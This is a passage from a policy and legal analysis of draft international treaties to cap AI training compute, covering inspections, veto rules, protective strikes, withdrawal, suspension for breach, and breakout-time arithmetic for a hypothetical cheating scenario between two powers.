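Protecting whistleblowers could help because a training project needs many people, some of whom may fear its results. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total. They also considered paying whistleblowers, but note that a government might see this as paying its citizens to defect. Whistleblowers would be less of a risk to a state that keeps its project small and chooses its staff for loyalty.

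### Checking what the chips do

After finding a data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether its chips were training a model or only running one. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, would remain legal. Some ways of checking already exist:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can watch a site continuously. The IAEA already uses over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities.
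- Inspectors can measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. Slower cables would therefore let the owner run a model but make it hard to train a large one.
- The owner can declare what its chips have been computing, and inspectors can repeat some of that work to see whether they get the same result.

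None of these is yet a tested system for verifying a treaty between rivals. Scher and colleagues call research on the subject "nascent" and propose that the technical agency develop better tools. The greatest need is for secure controls on the chips themselves, which could report or restrict what a chip does without an inspector on site. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that such controls would take two to five years to develop for use against capable states that fear being caught. Scher and colleagues cited that estimate in 2025 and knew of no significant progress since.

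Until such controls exist, the draft requires inspectors to stay on site or the owner to turn the chips off. The same rule applies whenever the technical agency decides it cannot verify what the chips are doing. This is stricter than New START, which did not require a party that refused inspections to take its missiles out of service.

The draft allows military and intelligence data centres to give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automatic monitoring. Governments would probably insist on this, but a military site is also where a rival would expect to find a secret project. The paper acknowledges that other parties might consider the different treatment unfair.

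The restrictions on research would be harder still to verify. The agency could interview scientists, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Large projects would probably attract notice, but a few people can develop a new method on ordinary computers. The paper also warns that checking inference could become necessary if existing models became able to do AI research themselves, and that nobody knows how reliable such checks would be.

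### Who decides that a party has cheated

The draft gives the most important decisions to an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical agency's decisions.

If American intelligence found signs of an undeclared data centre in China, the United States would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the United States found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site at short notice. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Until they arrived, officials from other parties could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

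The deadlines are short, but China could block the inspection by voting against it, and the United States could do the same if it were accused. Either country could also veto a formal decision that a violation has occurred. After such a decision, the Council could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. The two powers could do all of this to a third country within days, but they would need the accused's consent to do any of it to each other.

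The MIRI draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but keeps the veto that the negotiators of both the convention and the Iran deal were trying to avoid. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The Iran deal's reversed vote likewise kept the accused country's allies from blocking a response.

A reasonable argument for the veto is that the agreement needs both the United States and China, and neither is likely to join if other states can send inspectors to its military bases against its will. Both would also receive everything the technical agency collects, so each could reach its own conclusion. The accuser could learn only a little from a refusal, because an innocent government might also refuse an inspection to protect other secrets.

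At declared sites, inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so a country that suspects a violation can veto the run. The draft does not specify what reasons inspectors need, so they could also block harmless runs to hold back a competitor. The accused country would have to take a complaint about a blocked run to the same Council.

### Protective actions

The draft allows any party to act without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These "protective actions" include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the acting state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

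The attacking party must also publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the attack meets these terms.

A party may need less evidence than it first appears. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and an accuser could hardly prove that a half-finished run would produce such a system. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. On a literal reading, this presumption covers an unreported run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the banned amount. Attacking such a run would probably be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

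The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted wrongly. But its only members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against its own attack. An accuser therefore needs the other power's consent to inspect a building on its territory, but not to bomb it. If the accused refuses an inspection, the accuser's remaining options under the text include sanctions and force, but few measures of intermediate severity.

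Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should be explicit about the right to attack a dangerous AI project, because states might attack one whatever the treaty contains, and a clear text could deter cheating and discourage attacks on false pretexts. They base this right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it permits force against a danger that has not yet arisen. A state that never joined the agreement would also not have accepted the draft's wider interpretation of self-defence.

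The paper cites the strikes on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes also left the IAEA unable to monitor Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre might similarly destroy the chips inside and end the inspections that would have revealed other chips.

### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI agreement would have no end date. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in New START. During that year, it would have to help the others make sure it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to destroy all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or send them abroad to a place the Council approved.

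Under New START, a state that withdrew would have kept all its missiles and could have built more after three months. The MIRI agreement also allows withdrawal, but a state that left would keep only scattered groups of 16 chips or fewer, so it could not run existing AI services on a large scale at home. It would also remain subject to protective actions if it later tried to build superintelligence.

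The authors give two reasons for a strict exit clause. One state's departure might lead others to start racing, and a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leave. They acknowledge that their demands go beyond the historical precedents they found, and that barriers to leaving may fail, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions.

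A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger seems unlikely to hand over technology it thinks it needs. The paper mentions some ways to make a handover easier to enforce. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so either could permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries. These measures would make a sudden withdrawal less useful, but a rival could misuse a switch during an unrelated crisis.

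### No right to suspend

None of the draft's fifteen articles lets an injured party suspend its own duties. Every remedy applies to the violator. The parties could agree to raise the training limits after a breach, but only if both the United States and China consent.

The power to refuse approval for training runs is the closest thing in the draft to a limited response. If the United States believed that China was cheating, American inspectors could reject every Chinese run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP until China answered the complaint. Such refusals would resemble a countermeasure, except that they seem to break no rule in the draft. They would not give the United States the right to exceed a limit itself.

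The omission fits the agreement's premise that any superintelligence would kill everyone. When Russia deploys a missile, the United States can partly restore its security by deploying one too. If the premise is right, an American superintelligence offers no protection from a Chinese one, and a right to suspend the limit would permit the disaster that the agreement is meant to prevent. The only useful response to a violation would then be to stop the violator.

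A government that thinks the danger is smaller might fear a rival's lead more than the technology, and want the right to resume training if the rival cheats. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, but the draft gives those leaders no orderly way to end the agreement and build.

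An injured party could still rely on the general law of treaties on material breach, since nothing in the MIRI draft expressly excludes it. But a party could not easily do what Russia did in 2023, when it dropped verification and kept the limits. The MIRI draft requires states to turn off chips that nobody can verify, so a state that sent the inspectors away would also have to close its data centres or commit a further violation.

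### Two other texts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same training limits, chip-cluster rule and twelve-month exit, but gives decisions to a larger body, an Executive Council of fifteen members that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would decide most matters by majority. No member would have a veto, so eight members could approve an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection.

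This would make the inspection clause much stronger on paper but give the two leading AI powers more reason to stay out. Decisions might also be slower if fifteen governments have to examine secret intelligence. The annotations concede that their writers are "not well-versed in international law". The Scher draft justifies its smaller Council by the actual distribution of power and the need to act quickly.

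Ordinary members would also have more protection under the book's version. Any party could block an amendment to the main text, whereas under the Scher draft the United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone. A member such as Belgium could then join under one set of limits and later be bound by different ones, with withdrawal as its only formal remedy. The book's version would also be easier on developers, because a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead if the agency did not reply within thirty days.

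*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older and much shorter text, leaves most of these questions open. It also sets a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban covers possessing and using AI systems as well as developing them, so governments would have to shut down existing models above the limit, including GPT-4. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. The parties would review the limit every year and expect to lower it.

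Miotti's main safeguard is to have each government develop and regularly test a plan for stopping a dangerous training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit. Such a plan is useful when a company breaks the rules and its government wants to stop it, but it does little about a government that is cheating. The treaty would leave inspections and a permanent agency to later negotiations.

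The draft treaty also names nobody to decide whether a party has broken it. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, so each would act on its own judgment if talks failed, as under New START. A party could leave on six months' notice after explaining the extraordinary events that led to its decision, and it could keep its chips. The treaty could enter into force after only two states ratified it, so it would be easy to start but might not include the leading AI powers.

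### Five years or decades

Finke's proposal of July 2026 deals mainly with how an agreement should end. He assumes a limit on computation similar to MIRI's, with China and the NATO countries as parties. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

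| Draft | Who decides on a violation | Notice for withdrawal | What a leaving state must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Nobody; the parties negotiate | 6 months | Nothing |
| If Anyone Builds It | Fifteen-member council, by majority | 12 months | Covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | 12 months | The same |
| Finke | Left open | 4 months | Nothing |

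None of the four contains a right to suspend.

Finke wants short notice in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. With four months' notice, the parties could be free to resume development by the time the outsider was ready, whereas twelve months' notice might bind them for another eight months while it overtook them.

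He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had no clause of this kind, and to the disputes over withdrawals from later treaties. Several parties to the Washington treaty built oversized ships, which makes it a doubtful model. Removing the clause could also make suspension more attractive, because a dissatisfied party would have fewer lawful ways out.

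Such a party might then claim a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the rise of an outside competitor is a likely example. But the law excludes changes that the parties foresaw, which would include this one if the negotiators had read his paper.

Finke acknowledges that if companies expect the five-year agreement to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing for a rapid restart. They could buy chips and collect data without breaking the limit, and the parties might have to add new restrictions to stop them. Scher and colleagues object to short pauses because they think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence. They would rather have an agreement that governments can end early than one that expires before the work is finished.

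The two proposals also make different assumptions about outsiders. Finke assumes that the parties might not be able to stop another country from catching up, so they must be able to leave quickly. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the parties would deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment, and would use force if that failed. A party would have little need for a four-month exit if those measures worked, but if they failed, a government that wanted to leave would face a year's wait and the loss of its data centres while a competitor was still building.

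## Suspension applied to a limit on AI training

Since the draft agreements contain no right to suspend, a government that thought its rival was cheating would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Suppose two powers, A and B, have agreed to cap every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need both governments' approval, and any cluster larger than 16 H100s must be in a declared building. On 1 March, A accuses B of carrying out a run far above the cap in an undeclared building with 100,000 H100s. B replies that it uses the chips to forecast the weather for its air force, and it refuses to admit inspectors. A gives B 60 days to comply, as the United States gave Russia in 2018, and says it will suspend the cap if B does not.

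No published work appears to analyse such a case, so the scenario, its arithmetic and the judgments about it are original to this report except where a source is cited.

### How much training fits into a notice period

Scher and colleagues define an H100 by its peak speed of 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. Large training runs use only part of that. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak, the whole building performs

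$$100{,}000 \times 4\times10^{14} = 4\times10^{19}\ \text{operations a second}$$

At that speed, B reaches the cap of 10²⁴ in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours, and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The MIRI draft's estimate of 3 hours is based on faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

The table shows how much B could compute in the same building during each waiting period. The last column gives the smallest cluster that could reach the cap in that time. The six days in the first row are the draft's five days for an explanation plus one day for admitting inspectors. They include no time for the Executive Council to decide.

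| Waiting period | Total computation | Multiple of the cap | Smallest cluster that reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 4,800 chips |
| 60 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 207 | 480 chips |
| 3 months | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 311 | 320 chips |
| 12 months | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,261 | 80 chips |

A 60-day demand therefore leaves B time for a run about 200 times the cap. B would need data, software and engineers ready on the first day, but a government planning to cheat would have prepared them. A also doesn't know when the run began. If B started in February, the run may have finished before A complained.

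B could manage with a much smaller building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A cluster of between 480 and 10,000 chips could break the cap within 60 days, and A might not see it from space. Other sources also leave gaps. The paper cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence services could presumably do better.

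The result is very different if the 100,000 chips are already under joint monitoring. If inspectors notice the run after an hour and cut the power, B will have completed about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of the cap. A notice period of 60 days or even twelve months does no harm if the chips stay off, or run only approved work, until it ends.

This works only if B can't remove the inspectors first. If soldiers lock the gate and the chips keep running, B passes the cap in about seven hours. Joint monitoring therefore needs a way to stop the chips without the host's cooperation.

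The parties could get more time by giving up the chips. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can still use existing AI, and they rely on monitoring to make up for the short breakout time.

### What the smaller limits protect

Sixteen H100s working at the same rate would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Both times are longer than under the MIRI draft's faster assumption. Under either assumption, most of the breakout time comes from the rule on cluster size, since a party that obeys it would need years to break the cap instead of the hours it would take with 100,000 chips in one place.

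That makes it risky to suspend only the sublimits. If A answered B's refusal by dropping the cluster rule and the inspections while promising to keep the cap, much as Russia kept New START's ceilings in 2023, it could gather its chips in undeclared buildings without breaking its promise. It could then exceed the cap within seven hours at any time. After 2023, the United States could still be fairly sure that Russia had not built up on a large scale. B would have no similar assurance, because it could see A's buildings by satellite but not the work inside them.

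A cheat could also try to stay under the sublimit in each place. Thirty rooms with 16 chips each hold 480 chips, enough to reach the cap in about 60 days if the rooms can work together efficiently. The chips would cost $15 million, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The MIRI draft would count the rooms as a single cluster if they shared a task or had fast enough connections. But an inspector in any one room would find a legal number of chips, and would have to trace the cables or data traffic to discover the violation.

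Better training methods would make this easier. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after three years 18 chips, just over the draft's limit of 16, could produce in 60 days what 480 chips produce in that time now.

### Which breaches should count as material

The cap is clearly essential to the treaty's purpose, so a serious violation of it would be a material breach. But suppose inspectors find a run of 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5 per cent over the cap, at one of B's declared sites. With 100,000 chips, B's engineers could go that far over by letting the run continue 21 minutes too long.

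The parties could also disagree in good faith about how many operations a training run used. The MIRI draft counts operations either in the format used or as their half-precision equivalent, whichever gives the higher number. A company that counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation would report 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that the draft counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴.

A could sensibly treat a small, declared overshoot as a violation that B must explain and correct, but not as grounds for suspension. American and Soviet negotiators made a similar allowance for slightly oversized nuclear tests. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, an uncertainty that Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposed treaty, compares to driving towards a cliff in fog. That uncertainty could justify a stricter response,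 but Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, partly to leave a margin, and a 5 per cent overshoot uses up very little of it. Repeated overshoots, or one that B had hidden, would justify a harsher view.

The best test of whether an undeclared cluster is a material breach seems to be how quickly it could reach the cap. A university that forgot to register 24 chips would need over three years, while the building in A's accusation would need seven hours. If A needs 60 days to notice a run and respond, a cluster of more than about 480 chips could break the cap before A acted, so it makes sense to call hiding one that large a material breach. The parties could write that threshold into the treaty. They would have to count all of a government's hidden clusters together, because otherwise it could hide ten clusters of 400 chips each. A state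 might also fail to declare chips that smugglers had hidden from it, so it should have a short period in which to bring newly discovered clusters under monitoring.

A refused inspection proves less, since B may have military secrets in the building. Delay is also much more dangerous here than at a missile base, because B could complete three and a half training runs of the maximum legal size each day that the 100,000 chips keep running.

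The treaty could let B refuse entry if B switched the building off until the dispute was settled. A could check this from outside, because the chips draw about 70 megawatts. B would object that A could then close any military data centre by making an accusation. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and a similar limit here would reduce this abuse but not prevent it. If B refused entry and kept the power on, A would have a good claim of material breach, even without proof that B had trained anything.

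### A trained model outlasts the dispute

Suspension is supposed to leave the parties able to return to the treaty. Suppose B gives in on the sixtieth day. It admits the run, opens the building and puts the chips under monitoring. But B still has the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. B could delete the model while inspectors watched and keep a copy somewhere else, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not do with the intermediate-range missiles they destroyed.

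Monitoring would still have some value. Serving a large model to millions of users takes many chips, and inspectors at declared data centres could refuse to let B run the model there. They could do much less about small-scale use on undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which requires more invasive checks. If A and B resumed the treaty, they might therefore have to make it stricter.

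A would probably ask for something in return, such as a copy of B's model or permission for one equally large run. Either would restore the balance, but both countries would then have a model trained with 200 times the legal amount of computation.

A false accusation could lead to the same result. Suppose that A suspends the cap on 30 April and trains for 60 days, and that inspectors then find that the building in B really was used to forecast the weather. A could have scrapped missiles built in response to a false alarm, but it can't give up what it has gained from training in any way that B can verify. B, which never cheated, now has a strong claim to an equal training run.

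The law of countermeasures also counts against an oversized training run, because a countermeasure must be reversible as far as possible and a trained model is permanent. Suspension for material breach doesn't have to be reversible in this way. But while a treaty is suspended, the parties must still refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption, and B could argue that training a permanent, forbidden model is such an act.

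### Whether A should answer in kind

Those who fear losing control over AI would oppose A matching B's run. If Scher is right that a superintelligence with aims unlike ours would kill its builder too, A's run would only add a second risk of the same disaster, and A would be rushing.

The argument for matching starts from what happens to A if it waits and survives. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rivals, works out when a government that has detected a violation would do better to restart its own development. It should restart if

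$$(1-p_2)\,\chi Z > (c-d) + (p_2-p_1)\,Y$$

Here $Z$ is the value of controlling advanced AI, and $\chi$ is the share of that control A would win in a race. $Y$ is the value of surviving, apart from any control. The probability of catastrophe is $p_1$ if only B advances and $p_2$ if both do. A's costs of developing and of pausing are $c$ and $d$. The left side is A's expected gain from racing, and the right side is the added cost and danger.

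With Gan's illustrative numbers, $Z$ is 4, $Y$ is 1, $\chi$ is a half, $p_1$ is 0.2, $p_2$ is 0.4, and racing costs 0.6 more than pausing. The left side comes to 1.2 and the right side to 0.8, so A should restart. With the other numbers unchanged, racing stops being worthwhile once $p_2$ rises above about 0.53. Much of the disagreement between the two views is therefore about how much danger A's own run would add. Gan stresses that no evidence establishes the values of survival and control, so the model can show what the decision depends on but not what a real government should do.

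Gan also tries much higher risks, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With these risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and A would rather wait than respond to a violation. B knows this, so A's threat to restart no longer deters it. The threat becomes credible after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. Someone who accepts Scher's premise therefore has to find another way to deter B, which helps explain why the MIRI draft relies so heavily on stopping the violator.

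In an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI concedes that governments may not follow its advice. A state that has its own chips and isn't sure it can stop a violator may abandon the agreement and join the race.

How long A can safely wait depends on which side was ahead. In Gan's main example, B is six months behind, and if it cheats from the start of the pause, it takes twelve months to catch up with a halted A. B makes most of its early progress by copying A, and has less left to copy as it catches up. But B's computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched later moves faster. B catches up in 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year of the pause, and in 5.7 months if it starts after two. A 60-day demand therefore uses about a sixth of A's time to respond if B cheats from the start, and about a third if B starts after two years.

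In the model, A's time to respond shrinks as B's research capacity grows, so a treaty with a fixed notice period gives less protection as it ages. The negotiators could make the period shorter over time. They could also limit the production of new chips to restrain that growth.

The time is even shorter when the two sides are nearly equal. If B has as much computing capacity as A but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. If the two are level, any secret advance puts B ahead immediately.

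A may still regain the lead if B overtakes it, though. In Gan's main example, A could wait out a full 36-month pause while B cheated and still be the first to reach AI better than the best human experts, because A's research is much faster than B's at the same level of ability and B has no one to copy once it is ahead. Restarting at once makes sense only if B could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling A's data centres.

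A also has a reason to check its evidence first because training is fast. If its data and software were ready, A could train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of its own chips in 29 days. Checking for a week would delay that model by a week, while starting immediately on a false accusation would do permanent damage. A could prepare during that week without exceeding the cap, although B would probably see this as evidence that A had never meant to observe the cap.

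### Remedies that leave the cap in place

A could respond in several ways without training a larger model. Most of the faster responses apply to chips that the parties have declared, but A's accusation concerns chips that B has not declared.

| Remedy | Who acts | Effect on B's declared chips | Effect on the undeclared building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding benefits or data | A alone | Blocks runs that need approval | None directly |
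| Pause order | The treaty body | Stops training for a time | None unless B obeys |
| Freeze under joint control | A, if it holds a key | Stops the chips within minutes | None |
| Short automatic suspension | Nobody; the treaty sets the rule | Blocks runs for a fixed period | None directly |
| Outside enforcement | A or a coalition | May cut off, seize or destroy them | May close or destroy it |

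**Withholding benefits.** A can refuse to approve B's runs and end any access B has to shared computing. MIRI wants such access to be a reward for joining. The 2025 paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests stronger penalties, such as restricting trade and revoking the licences that chips would need to keep working. It compares these penalties to the loss of peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

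This is the easiest response to reverse, and A can start the same day. It could give B a reason to open the building if B is innocent and wants its approvals back, but it may be too weak against a great power with 100,000 hidden chips, which does not need a shared data centre. A should be more careful about withholding data on its own training, because B might then suspect A of preparing a secret run. A would also be unwise to withhold safety research. Gan finds that a verified promise to match each other's safety work can make an agreement last longer, and if A stopped sharing its results, B's secret model might become more dangerous to both.

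Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical agency can halt a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The agency could use the same power when A accuses B of a violation, stopping all training above 10²² FLOP in both countries for, say, 14 days while inspectors investigate. Nobody would have to find B guilty first, and if B were innocent, it would lose only two weeks.

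B's veto is a problem if B can use it before the order takes effect, so the negotiators would need to let the order run for its full 14 days whatever either government did. A might also time an accusation to interrupt an important run in B. Applying the pause to both countries makes this less attractive, unless A has no runs under way. If A's accusation is true, computing in the hidden building will continue during the pause. In 14 days, the building could complete about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 48 times the cap.

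**Freezing chips under joint control.** Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort for monitored chips, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Finke describes a stronger version from earlier work, where each party holds a key to the other's AI infrastructure and can halt the other's development by withholding it. Unlike a switch that destroys the chips, a key lets A end the freeze as soon as B complies.

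A complete freeze would also shut down AI services unrelated to the dispute, perhaps including some that hospitals and banks depend on. B could then fairly call the response disproportionate and freeze A's chips in return. A better design would only slow the connections between groups of chips, so finished models could keep running.

A key is useful only for chips that have the right controls. Finke assumes that the parties won't have such a system, in which case reputation would be their main reason to comply. Strong control over declared chips may also encourage a cheat to use hidden ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on activity inside monitored facilities than on finding what lies outside them. A freeze would do little to stop the alleged secret run, though it would prevent B from adding its declared chips to it.

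The treaty could specify that a refused inspection automatically suspends all approvals for B for 14 days. The suspension would then end unless B was still refusing the inspection. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, and neither government would have to choose publicly between retaliating and backing down.

But this rule must never suspend the cap itself. If either party had 100,000 chips ready, it could train a model at more than three times the limit during a one-day suspension, and the model would remain after the suspension ended. With that many chips, any suspension longer than seven hours is effectively permanent.

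If the only consequence is that approvals lapse, B may accept two weeks without them in order to finish a secret run. The treaty could make each further suspension longer, or add a freeze if B refuses twice. Either change would deter some violations but would also make a mistaken accusation more harmful, so the later steps should require better evidence than the first.

**Outside enforcement** is the only remedy in the table that can reach the undeclared building without B's consent. It covers the sanctions and the protective actions in the MIRI draft. MIRI points out that a country cut off from new chips would weaken gradually as its hardware wore out and became obsolete, but that would not stop a training run that takes hours or weeks.

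An attack might not stop B's training either. If B wanted a model only slightly over the cap, it would have finished long before A's aircraft arrived. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, B would have completed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the tenth day. If A struck then, B could continue at another site from the latest saved copy of the model, since developers usually save copies during training.

Scher and colleagues think that states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage. They may be right about the physical damage, but B's response is the larger danger. A nuclear-armed government that believes its data centre was only running weather forecasts may retaliate despite the promise in the draft not to. It might well also expel the inspectors from its declared sites. Before A could defend using force, it would need strong evidence that a dangerous training run was still under way,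 that the run would continue long enough for an attack to matter, and that no safer method could stop it.
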